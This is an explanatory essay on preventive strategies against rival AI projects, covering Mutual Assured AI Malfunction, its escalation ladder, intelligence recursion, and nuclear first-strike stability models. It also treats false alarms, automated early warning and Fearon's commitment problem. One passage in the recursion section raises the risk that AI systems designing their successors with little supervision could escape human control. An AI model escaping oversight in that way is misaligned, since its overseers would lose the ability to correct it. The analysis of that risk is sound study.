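# First-strike incentives in preventive AI strategies

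## What is a preventive AI strategy?

A preventive AI strategy is a state's plan to sabotage or attack a rival's artificial intelligence project before it gives the rival a lead no one else could counter. The idea comes from preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. The best-known AI version appears in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that states could deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to wreck any project that came too close to it. They named this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which the United States and the Soviet Union could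 each destroy the other even after absorbing an attack.

A preventive AI strategy calls for force, digital or physical, against an AI project that has not yet harmed anyone. This distinguishes it from governments' other options in an AI rivalry, which are to try to win it, bargain over limits, or concentrate on surviving whatever comes. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to do roughly the last of these.

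### Why a lead in AI might be decisive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all of them. The military worry is what one state could do with such a system while its rivals had nothing comparable.

Strategists who hold this worry expect AI to give one state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on its rivals, including nuclear powers. Nuclear powers make this standard hard to meet. The United States spends many times more than Russia on its armed forces but still cannot dictate to it, because Russia could retaliate with nuclear weapons. An AI lead would be decisive only if it removed a rival's ability to retaliate in this way.

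Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, write that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could quickly develop new weapons, possibly including missile defences, next-generation drones and highly destructive cyberweapons. They put more weight on the pace than on any single weapon, because the leader would develop and field each new breakthrough before anyone else could respond to the last. Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, similarly told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025 that AGI might bring a first-mover advantage through "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025).

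Hendrycks and Khoja write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. A government in that position has to plan for what its rival could do, because it cannot make the rival keep its promises.

These are forecasts, and many analysts doubt them. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that weapons developed in one country have historically spread fast to others able to build them, and predicts that AI capabilities will spread even faster. On that view, the US-Chinese competition has no end point, and a temporary lead brings little advantage. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) likewise argues that AGI would not automatically give a country dominance. But even if the forecasts are wrong, a government may adopt a preventive strategy if it believes strongly enough that its rival might gain a decisive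 lead.

### Intelligence recursion

The United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, have asked how either country could gain a decisive lead. The usual answer is an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes this from AI-assisted research, in which human researchers still run the work and use AI tools to speed it up.

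A recursion might turn a small lead into a large one. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has speculated about AI systems doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". At the slower of those rates, a tenfold speed-up, a state that started its recursion three months ahead of its rival would complete two and a half years' worth of research before the rival started.

In the three months the rival needs to reach the same starting point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in thirty months at the old pace. When the rival begins its own recursion, it is still three months behind, but that gap now represents ten times as much progress. At the faster rate of a decade of progress per month, the gap would represent thirty years of progress.

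The calculation assumes that only research speed matters. Chip shortages, slow experiments or diminishing returns would shrink the gap, perhaps by a lot. Still, it shows that being months apart is reassuring only while both sides progress at roughly today's speed.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion reaching superintelligence in months to years. They are replying to another critic, David Abecassis, who thinks it could take days to weeks. The length of the recursion matters to any plan for sabotage because a rival would have only that long to notice it and respond.

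The state that started a recursion might also lose control of the resulting systems, because AI systems would be designing their own successors with very little human supervision. Rivals could therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeded or failed, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that even the state's allies would be gravely concerned.

### Preventive and preemptive strikes

A preventive strike is an attack that a state launches to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later, when the rival is not about to attack. For example, in June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Iraq had no nuclear weapon and was not about to attack, but Israel's government feared what Iraq might do with a bomb years later.

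A preemptive strike is an attack that a state launches because it believes its rival is about to attack. In the standard example, Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, after Egypt had moved troops into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack, but the label depends on what the attacker believed. The Royal Australian Air Force similarly distinguishes preventive action, which stops an adversary from acquiring a capability, from preemptive action, which responds to an obvious threat of attack.

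Writing about AI often ignores this distinction. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presented MAIM to a general audience, calls the threatened act "preemptive sabotage" but also says that a destabilizing AI project should "provoke retaliation". The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* uses both "preemptive strikes" and "retaliatory sabotage". Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as "AI preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By the definitions above, that action is preventive, because it targets a capability Iran does not yet have. Other texts are more careful. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the MAIM proposal, says that states may "preventively sabotage" competing projects, and Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial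 Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could tempt states into war to secure its advantages or deny them to rivals.

Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war, and that powerful nations would see a rival with sole access to it as an imminent threat to their existence. If one accepts this, sabotage looks like self-defence against an attack already under way. But the imminent threat they describe is a capability, and its owner may not have decided whether to use it to disarm everyone else. Nearly every strike envisaged under MAIM is therefore preventive in the strict sense.

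The distinction also affects what a government has to know. A government considering a preemptive strike looks for signs that a rival is preparing to attack, such as troops massing at a border. One considering a preventive strike has to predict that the rival's project will work, that the result will be decisive, and that the rival will use it badly.

### First strikes, second strikes and hair triggers

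In nuclear strategy, a first strike is the attack that opens the fighting, usually with the aim of destroying the forces the opponent could retaliate with. It may be preventive, preemptive or simply aggressive. A second strike is the victim's retaliation with its surviving forces. A state has a second-strike capability if its forces can survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker. Missile submarines hidden at sea are the usual example.

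A first-strike incentive is the gain a state expects from striking first rather than waiting and risking an attack or falling behind. Nuclear strategists mostly worried about being attacked. With AI, falling behind is the larger concern, because a state may fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage before using any force. Crisis stability exists when neither side would gain by striking first, even if both fear war.

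A state with a hair-trigger posture uses force on early warning, with little time to check whether the warning is true. The familiar example is nuclear missiles kept ready to launch in the minutes between a radar alarm and the expected impact. An AI equivalent would be a state that prepares sabotage in advance and carries it out on the first report that a rival has begun a recursion.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

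The case for MAIM rests on the two dangers already described, a rival that dominates and a rival that loses control, and on the claim that AI projects are vulnerable. Advanced AI development needs hardware worth billions of dollars in data centres too large to hide easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax and that protecting a project properly would take time and effort away from the race. States would therefore have both the motive and the means to disrupt a rival's project. A government that understood this, the argument goes, would hesitate to bid for dominance.

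Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang presented MAIM partly as a description of the present, writing that it already captures the strategic position of the leading AI powers. Other statements of the idea are less definite about timing. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* says that states are "already approaching" such a dynamic, and the article in Time predicts that MAIM will "become the default regime" as nations become aware of it. The difference matters because, although the means of sabotage may well exist today, a threat deters only a government that knows about it and believes it.

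The proposal also has a prescriptive half, which would turn what Hendrycks and Khoja call "unstructured preemption" into something more orderly. Its main instrument is an escalation ladder, an ordered list of responses from mild to severe. The image comes from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, whose ladder, as the Modern War Institute's *Escalation to Nuclear War in the Digital Age* recounts, had forty-four rungs and ended with nuclear attacks on civilian populations. The ladder for AI is much shorter:

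1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage, which degrades the rival's work without announcing who did it.
3. Overt cyberattack on the facilities the project depends on.
4. Kinetic attack, meaning physical destruction of data centres or related infrastructure.
5. Broader hostilities, in which the conflict spreads beyond the AI project.

Steps on the lower rungs may slow the project, and they signal that worse could follow, which gives the rival a chance to stop. Kahn thought of escalation as largely a matter of perception, and a ladder here likewise helps only if the rival interprets each step as the state taking it intended. The rival could mistake covert sabotage for an ordinary technical fault, or an overt cyberattack for the opening of a war.

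Alongside the ladder, states would discuss redlines, stated or understood limits that should bring a response if crossed. The paper's main candidate is the intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja reject "AGI" as a redline because the term means too little for a rival to know what it must not do. They also want states to avoid hardening their AI facilities in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation, and to build up inspection and verification over time. They regard the arrangement as temporary, meant to hold off a destabilizing project for some years until states can move to a verifiable regime.

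Accounts of the proposal differ on whether states would only threaten sabotage or carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja mostly write about threats. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument as a prediction that countries will forcibly stop their rivals through cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. The difference matters because deterrence has worked when nobody has to carry out the threat. If states attack one project after another, they are practising prevention, even if they call it deterrence.

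Like nuclear deterrence, MAIM relies on each side being vulnerable to the other, and on the hope that fear of the response will keep everyone from making the dangerous move. In the nuclear case, Time's article explains, the prospect of retaliation discourages each side from striking first. That retaliation would come after an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that retaliatory strikes are not MAIM's core mechanism. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, writing that under MAIM states disrupt a project when they perceive it as an imminent threat, "not in response to an attack".

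The rest of the argument depends on this point about timing. A submarine that can retaliate today can also retaliate next month, so its owner can wait to see what the other side does. Sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds, because afterwards the rival may be able to block it or deter it with the threat of severe punishment. Suppose a government's analysts believe that a rival will reach superintelligence in six to eighteen months. To be sure of acting in time, the government would have to act within six months, even though the danger might still be a year further off or might never arrive.

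Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to turn an existing impulse toward sabotage into deterrence. They concede that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could drive states toward early or mistaken escalation, but attribute this risk to the race for superintelligence in general. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* treats MAIM as a system of threats of preventive war and favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. The central disagreement is whether a government that held such a threat, and could see the time for using it running out, would grow calmer or strike sooner.

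## Why does a secure ability to retaliate make it safer to wait?

Nuclear strategists studied a similar question in the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union was building missiles that could reach American bomber bases with very little warning. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that peace depended on whether each side's weapons would still work after the other had attacked them, not just on both sides having the bomb. He was disagreeing with most commentators, who believed that nuclear weapons had made a major war almost impossible because both sides would perish in it.

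Wohlstetter was responding in part to the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that a Russian attack would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the Americans spread the bombers over ten bases and gave each a very strong shelter, any one of them would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack the Russians could direct at it.

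Surviving an attack is only one of six hurdles that Wohlstetter lists for a retaliatory force. The force must also be affordable and safe to run in peacetime. After an attack, its commanders must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through. Its bombers or missiles then need enough fuel to reach enemy territory, and they must get past the defences and destroy targets that may be sheltered or evacuated. A force that fails at any of these does not deter, and making one hurdle easier to clear can make another harder. Missile submarines, for example, are very hard to find but also hard to communicate with.

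### Large forces that cannot survive an attack

Counting weapons is a poor way to judge a deterrent. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and equipment, cost about half a billion dollars over five years. If the squadron stood unprotected on one airfield, a single Soviet missile costing sixteen million dollars might destroy it. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he estimated that the attacker would have a cost advantage of about ten to one.

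Wohlstetter was especially worried about Thor and Jupiter, the first American intermediate-range missiles, which were planned for Europe. They would be close to the Soviet Union, apparently without bomb-resistant shelters, and their liquid-oxygen fuel would make them slow to launch. They were unlikely to survive an attack, so they would be poor weapons for retaliation. Soviet planners might conclude that they were meant for a surprise attack, for which they would be very good. Wohlstetter thought such a force "would tend to provoke rather than to deter general war".

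The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) made the same point with bombers in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He wrote that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with only a 10% chance of surviving. Either force would have about 200 left to retaliate with. But the larger force could do far more damage in a surprise attack, so a rival has more to fear from it and more to gain by destroying it on the ground.

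Extra weapons help a state preserve its ability to retaliate if the attacker has to aim at each one separately. Schelling imagined a state that needs 100 missiles left after an attack to deter it, facing a rival whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying the one they are aimed at. If the state has 200 missiles, the rival needs slightly more than 200 to push the survivors below 100. If it has 400, the rival needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. Schelling warned against treating this as a general case for arms races. But the same arithmetic means that an agreement to cut both sides to very low numbers could make a surprise attack easier.

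### When striking first pays

In a simple model of a crisis between two states, neither state loses anything if peace holds. If war breaks out, the state that strikes first loses F and the state that is struck first loses S. Let q be the probability that one government assigns to being attacked if it waits.

Striking now brings a certain loss of F. Waiting brings a loss of S with probability q and no loss otherwise, so its expected loss is q × S. The state therefore prefers striking now when F is less than q × S, or equivalently when q, the probability of a threat, is greater than F/S. This ratio is the state's strike threshold.

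| | Both sides' forces are secure | Both sides' forces are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of striking first (F) | 95 | 40 |
| Cost of suffering the first strike (S) | 100 | 100 |
| Strike threshold (F/S) | 95% | 40% |
| Cost of striking a rival that would have kept the peace | 95 | 40 |
| Extra cost of waiting if the rival does attack (S − F) | 5 | 60 |

When forces are secure, a state that strikes first still suffers nearly full retaliation, so it saves only 5 by going first. It would have to be 95% sure of an attack before striking made sense. When forces are vulnerable, striking first destroys most of what the rival could retaliate with and saves 60. The state should then strike even if it thinks the rival will probably do nothing.

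The incentive to wait depends on how much better it is to go first than second. Making war less terrible would not by itself make anyone more patient. If F and S were 9.5 and 10, the threshold would still be 95%. Schelling compared the harm of wrongly attacking with the harm of wrongly waiting. With secure forces, attacking by mistake is nineteen times as harmful as waiting by mistake (95 against 5), while with vulnerable forces it is the less harmful error.

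In the model, F is high for the United States when *Soviet* forces would survive an American attack, so each state's willingness to wait depends on the safety of the other's weapons. Schelling accepted this uncomfortable implication. He argued that if the United States did not intend to strike first, it should want the Soviet Union to have undetectable missile submarines, because a Soviet government without that protection might attack out of fear. He thought that the US Navy had to search for ways to detect submarines but should hope that no such ways existed.

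A state may also suffer losses in peacetime. Wohlstetter listed events that could make waiting look very dangerous to Soviet leaders, such as a disastrous defeat in a smaller war or revolts in Eastern Europe that might spread to Russia. If a government expects to lose 30 even without a nuclear war, waiting means losing 100 with probability q and 30 otherwise. The threshold for striking first then falls only from 95% to about 93% with secure forces, but from 40% to about 14% with vulnerable ones. A secure second strike thus gives a state reason to wait even when it is losing elsewhere, provided that the expected loss is well below what it would suffer from retaliation.

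### How fear feeds on fear

So far q has been a fixed number, but each government's estimate of q depends on what it thinks the other fears. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) starts with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and the burglar may be about to shoot because he expects the householder to shoot out of that fear.

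Schelling found that fears of surprise attack do not always multiply between two perfectly rational players, although he had set out to prove that they do. He gave each player a fixed probability of attacking irrationally, known to both, and set the value of peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, suffering one at −0.5 and a simultaneous attack at 0. A player should then attack if the other's probability of irrational attack is above 50%. If it is 20% for both, neither chooses to attack, and worrying about the other's worries changes nothing. If it is 80% for one of them, the other should attack to forestall it, and both end up attacking, with no gradual spiral between the two outcomes.

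Fears multiply if nervous players become more likely to shoot as they grow more frightened. Schelling also showed how governments that calculate carefully could end up in the same spiral, because they have to rely on imperfect warning systems. A system can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or the reverse, and for any given equipment, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that thinks an attack is more likely will demand less evidence before it responds, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake. Its rival then has more reason to fear an attack and lowers its own standard of evidence too.

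Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side has a 10% chance of attacking for reasons of its own, plus 0.8 times q, its estimate of the chance that the other will attack. If q starts at 10%, it rises to 18%, then 24%, then 30%, and would eventually settle at 50%. But if forces are vulnerable and the threshold is 40%, q passes the threshold on the seventh step. Striking first is then the better choice for both sides, and war is practically certain. If forces are secure and the threshold is 95%, the same spiral stops at 50%, well below the level at which either side would do better to strike first.

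q would probably stop rising much sooner, because governments with secure forces have less reason to lower their standards out of fear. If each side added only 0.2 times the other's chance of attacking to its own, q would settle at 12.5%. Secure forces raise the threshold and also weaken the feedback that pushes q toward it.

Schelling concluded from this that a state can gain by visibly limiting its own ability to achieve surprise, or by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared the two states to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault, and argued that if one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

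### Missile defences and the ABM Treaty

RAND analysts later applied this kind of calculation to the superpowers' real forces. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) compared the cost of striking first (F) with the potential cost of waiting and risking an enemy attack (S). They considered first-strike stability a more demanding test of a nuclear force than deterrence. The concept is close to what other writers call crisis stability. In 1989 Kent and Thaler turned the comparison into an index by multiplying the two sides' ratios of F to S. An index near 1 means that neither side gains much by going first.

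With the figures in the table, the index is about 0.90 when both sides have secure forces, 0.38 when only one side's forces are vulnerable, and 0.16 when both sides' are. In the mixed case, the state with the secure force is tempted to attack because it could destroy most of its rival's retaliatory force. The state with the vulnerable force would gain little by striking first, but it has reason to fear an attack. The index leaves out q. It measures how easily fear could lead to war given each side's forces, so a low value does not mean that leaders are actually afraid.

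Missile defences can lower the index. Suppose that a state has 100 perfect interceptors and its rival has 1,000 missiles. If the rival attacks with all of them, 900 get through. But if the state strikes first and leaves the rival with 120, only 20 get through in retaliation. The interceptors stop a tenth of the full attack but five-sixths of the retaliation, so they lower F much more than S. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, judged first-strike stability robust at the time, but found that nationwide missile defences would generally erode it.

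The United States and the Soviet Union had accepted a version of this argument in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. They agreed not to build nationwide missile defences and limited themselves to two sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors per site. An amendment in 1974 cut this to one site each, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. The treaty preserved mutual vulnerability. Neither government would try to make its population safe from retaliation, so neither could expect to attack and escape the consequences. According to Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, a study he led for the Pentagon before the treaty found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any American investment in limiting damage by launching a larger attack, and for less money. This finding helped to shift US policy toward a secure second strike.

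### Time to check a warning

A state that can retaliate after an attack can wait until an attack has happened instead of acting on a prediction. Schelling noted that invulnerable forces would reduce both sides' need to react quickly to what might be a false alarm.

Suppose that a government in a crisis puts the chance of an attack on any given night at 1%. Its warning system detects 99% of real attacks, but it also raises a false alarm on 1% of the nights without one. Over 10,000 such nights, the alarm would sound on 99 of the 100 nights with an attack and on 99 of the 9,900 nights without one. So when the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is only 50%, even though the system is right 99% of the time.

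A government with a strike threshold of 40% would attack at that probability. A government with a threshold of 95% would wait and check a second, independent sensor. If this sensor is equally good and detects nothing, the probability falls back to 1%. If it also reports an attack, the probability rises to 99%. Even then, a government with submarines at sea could wait for the first explosion, since striking a few minutes earlier would save it very little.

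Wohlstetter described one way of gaining such time. Under the US Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure, bombers took off on a serious but ambiguous warning, which got them away from their vulnerable bases, and turned back unless they received a definite order to continue. If they had instead flown on to their targets unless recalled, a false alarm combined with a radio failure could have started a war. Missiles could not be reliably recalled after launch, so Wohlstetter expected governments to demand much clearer evidence before firing them. But a government can safely wait for that evidence only if its missiles are likely to survive the delay.

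### Launch on warning and the false alarms of 1979 and 1983

Nuclear states have not always used the time that a secure second strike gives them. The United States and Russia both have submarines that could retaliate after an attack, yet both also keep land-based missiles ready to launch before incoming missiles land, a posture known as launch on warning. One reason is that the rival knows where the missile silos are and might destroy many of them. Leaders may also fear that an attack would kill them or cut their communications before they could order retaliation, a problem Wohlstetter raised. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. Once officers have detected and assessed a launch, a president might have only minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and doing so on a false warning would mean striking first.

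On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado, showed a large Soviet missile attack heading for the United States. Officers alerted missile and bomber crews, and fighter aircraft took off. Meanwhile, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found that none had detected a launch. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. The alarm lasted about six minutes.

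The Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, when relations with the United States were very tense. Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system, reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned (Horowitz 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). Petrov later explained that he would have expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile launches.

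Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. This is hard to judge, because Petrov did not control any missiles and the decision to fire would still have been up to his superiors. In both cases, someone caught the false alarm by comparing the warning with other evidence before anyone fired. At NORAD this was a routine check of the sensors, while the Soviet case depended much more on Petrov's judgement, and a different officer might have passed the warning on as real.

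Wohlstetter had seen that protecting a force can add to this danger. Keeping bombers on higher alert or moving weapons around makes a deliberate attack less attractive but creates more opportunities for accidents. Secure forces remove a rational motive for striking early, but they do not prevent technical faults, and they help little if a government adopts procedures that leave no time to notice a fault.

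### Automation by insecure states

Horowitz's main argument applies this reasoning to AI in nuclear forces. He expects that the more confident a nuclear state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to automate its forces in dangerous ways. A confident state has little need to react faster and can reject systems that might fail, but a state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the opening minutes of a war may decide that speed is worth the risk. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted than the United States to make that choice.

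Automation could do the most harm in early warning. Nobody has a large set of real nuclear attacks to train an algorithm on, so developers would have to use simulated ones, and the system might fail in a situation the simulations left out. A government that trusted it completely might also remove the watch officers. Even if they stayed, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement over one's own, could make them less inclined than Petrov to suspect an error. Horowitz also presents the opposing case that a system that recognized launches faster could give leaders more time to think, and that armed forces have strong reasons to keep control of their most destructive weapons.

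The evidence for Horowitz's main claim is still thin, and he calls it an empirical question for the coming years. Russia is an awkward example because it has a large nuclear force but has reportedly kept Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system that could pass launch authority to lower commanders if it detected an attack and the leadership did not respond. Russia is also developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because it sees its conventional forces as inferior to America's, while the Modern War Institute points to Russia's lasting fears about the credibility of its deterrent.

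Perimeter also shows that the effect of automation depends on what triggers it. A system that acts only after an attack has killed the leadership could make leaders calmer, because they would not have to launch on a doubtful warning to be sure of retaliation. A system that fires on the warning itself is more dangerous because it removes the chance to check. North Korea's position is closer to the second kind. In 2022 it declared that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", which could mean acting before anyone had established what was happening.

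Rivals can make a state more likely to automate nuclear retaliation by weakening its confidence that it could strike back after an attack. The Modern War Institute suggests that American missile defences, including the planned Golden Dome system, may lead adversaries to see automation as a necessary part of retaliation. AI-assisted tracking of submarines and mobile missiles could have a similar effect if it worked, or if governments merely believed it did. Horowitz adds that states with less secure forces may also be the least willing to promise human control over nuclear launches, since automatic retaliation would benefit them most.

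## Why does a strategy of striking first push states to act early?

A government that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes its AI project, when the rival may be promising to use the results peacefully. If the government could trust that promise, it would have little reason to attack. Political scientists call this difficulty a commitment problem. Two states can both prefer a peaceful deal to war, but one of them will later have good reason to break it, and no higher authority can make it comply.

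The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments ever fight. War is destructive, so some settlement should always leave both sides better off than fighting. Governments may miss it because they hide their weaknesses and exaggerate their willingness to fight. But Fearon showed that even governments that know exactly how strong the other is and what it wants can end up at war if the balance of power between them is about to change.

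### Promises that a stronger state would break

Suppose two states dispute a territory over two years, and it is worth 100 a year to whoever holds it. A war costs each side 10, and the winner keeps the territory for the rest of the two years. The declining state has an 80% chance of winning a war this year but will have only a 10% chance next year.

If the declining state fights now, it expects 150 (80% of 200, minus 10 for the cost of the war), and the rising state expects only 30. Both would do better to divide the territory 80–20 in each year, which would give them 160 and 40. But next year the rising state could expect 80 from a war (90% of 100, minus 10), so it would no longer settle for 20. The declining state can therefore count on at most 20 next year. Even if it held the whole territory this year, it would end up with at most 120, so it fights now for 150.

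The rising state's leaders may sincerely want the 80–20 deal, since it would spare them a war they would probably lose. But they cannot bind themselves or their successors to keep it once they are stronger. Fearon concludes that a declining state may attack even if it never expects an invasion, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept". His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had conquered Saudi Arabia, but it would have had great bargaining power over a country that relied on oil.

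A slower shift in power can leave room for a deal. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 60%, the rising state could expect just 30 from a war next year. The declining state could then get up to 70 next year and up to 170 in total, so both states could do better by bargaining than by fighting. Robert Powell (2006) generalized this in *War as a Commitment Problem*, arguing that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. In the original example, the rising state's expected gain from war jumps by 50, from 30 to 80, while peace saves the two states only 20.

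An intelligence recursion could produce a very large shift in power within months. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to this case. A country that breaks a treaty today can expect others to trade and cooperate with it less. Such penalties would not constrain a country with a decisive advantage, so whether it kept its earlier promises would depend entirely on its goodwill. The author's personal estimate is that a country developing superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain such an advantage. The author adds that rivals could welcome the technology if its owner could somehow guarantee to share the benefits.

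The political scientist Jack Levy notes that even a limited shift in power can weaken a state's bargaining position enough to prompt a limited preventive strike. A compromise can also be dangerous if it adds to the rival's strength. In 1939 Stalin demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. Fearon recounts that the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and a war followed that both sides had wanted to avoid. A deal that let a rival keep a huge computing cluster for civilian research might cause similar fears, because the rival could later use it for a recursion.

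### When waiting costs the chance to strike

A reply to two scholars of preventive war, published on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, explains why a declining state has a window in which to attack. Military investments take time to make a state stronger, and its declining rival can act during the delay. With AI, the delay runs from the first signs of a dangerous project until its owner can protect it from any sabotage.

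A simple model shows how the end of this period affects a government's choice. The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter:

- L = 100 is the loss if the rival gains a decisive advantage.
- C = 20 is the cost of a strike, including the damage to relations.
- s = 0.8 is the chance that a strike now would stop the project.
- s′ is the chance that a later strike would stop it.
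- p is the probability, in the government's view, that the threat is real, meaning that the project will produce a decisive advantage if nobody stops it.

Suppose that waiting brings no new information and that the government will have no later chance to strike. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 × p, where p is the probability that the threat is real. If it strikes, it loses 20 for certain, plus an expected 20 × p because the strike may fail to stop a real threat. Striking reduces the expected loss from the rival by 80 × p, so it is worthwhile when 80 × p is more than 20, or when p is above 25%. In general, the strike threshold is C/(sL), where C is the certain loss from striking, s is the probability that a strike succeeds, and L is the loss from a real threat that isn't stopped.

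A government could therefore attack a project it considered probably harmless. If p were 30% and the government's estimates were sound, seven out of ten such strikes would hit a project that posed no threat. The threshold also falls as the feared loss grows. A government that put the loss at 1,000, perhaps because it expected to lose its independence permanently, would strike whenever p exceeded 2.5%.

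Now suppose that the government can wait, learn whether the threat is real, and strike only if it is. If the project is harmless, which has probability 1 − p, waiting saves the government the 20 it would have spent on the attack. But if the threat is real, waiting lowers the strike's chance of success from s to s′, which adds (s − s′) × 100 to the expected loss. Striking now is better when p × (s − s′) × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when p is above C/(C + (s − s′)L).

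| Chance that a later strike works (s′) | Expected loss from waiting if p is 30% | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 21 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 30 | 25% |

Striking immediately when p is 30% brings an expected loss of 26. The government should therefore wait in the first two cases and strike in the third. If a later strike would work just as well, the government should never attack before it is certain, because it loses nothing by waiting to find out.

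When a late strike has only a 20% chance of success (s′ = 0.2), the government still learns whether the threat is real, but too late to benefit from knowing. If the threat is real, a late strike brings a loss of 20 and leaves an 80% chance of losing another 100, so the government loses 100 on average whether it strikes or not. Its threshold for striking early is therefore 25%, the same as if it expected to learn nothing.

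A government may also be unsure when the window will close. Suppose it thinks a strike is equally likely to have an 80% or a 20% chance of working when the truth comes out. The average is 50%, so its threshold is again 40%. This uncertainty pushes it to act early in much the same way as knowing that the target will become harder to hit.

### Why retaliation has no such deadline

A threat to retaliate resembles the case in which s′ equals s, because secure submarines keep their value while their owner waits. A state that relies on sabotage learns more each month, but its chance of using that knowledge keeps shrinking.

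Secure nuclear forces can also make L smaller. Suppose a government expects its submarines to survive whatever weapons a rival's superintelligence might design. The rival's lead would still hurt but would not be decisive, so the government might put the loss at 40 instead of 100. With no later chance to strike, its threshold would rise from 25% to about 63%. If it put the loss at 25 or less, a strike would never be worth making. Much of the pressure to act early therefore comes from the fear that superintelligence could take away the ability to retaliate. No government can test in advance whether its forces would survive, so two governments with similar submarines might reach very different conclusions.

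### How precautions can bring on an attack

Supporters of MAIM hope that a state expecting sabotage will stop its project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the threat could lead countries to police themselves, but notes that stability requires each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. A target that does not want to stop has several other options, most of which make its work harder to see or sabotage.

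A state that expects an attack on its AI project can hide the project, for example by spreading the work among ordinary-looking data centres. It can harden its facilities by moving chips underground or cutting the project off from outside networks, or disperse them so that no single attack would be enough. Each of these measures makes a later strike less likely to work. The state can also rush to try to finish before the attack comes, which leaves its rival less time to decide.

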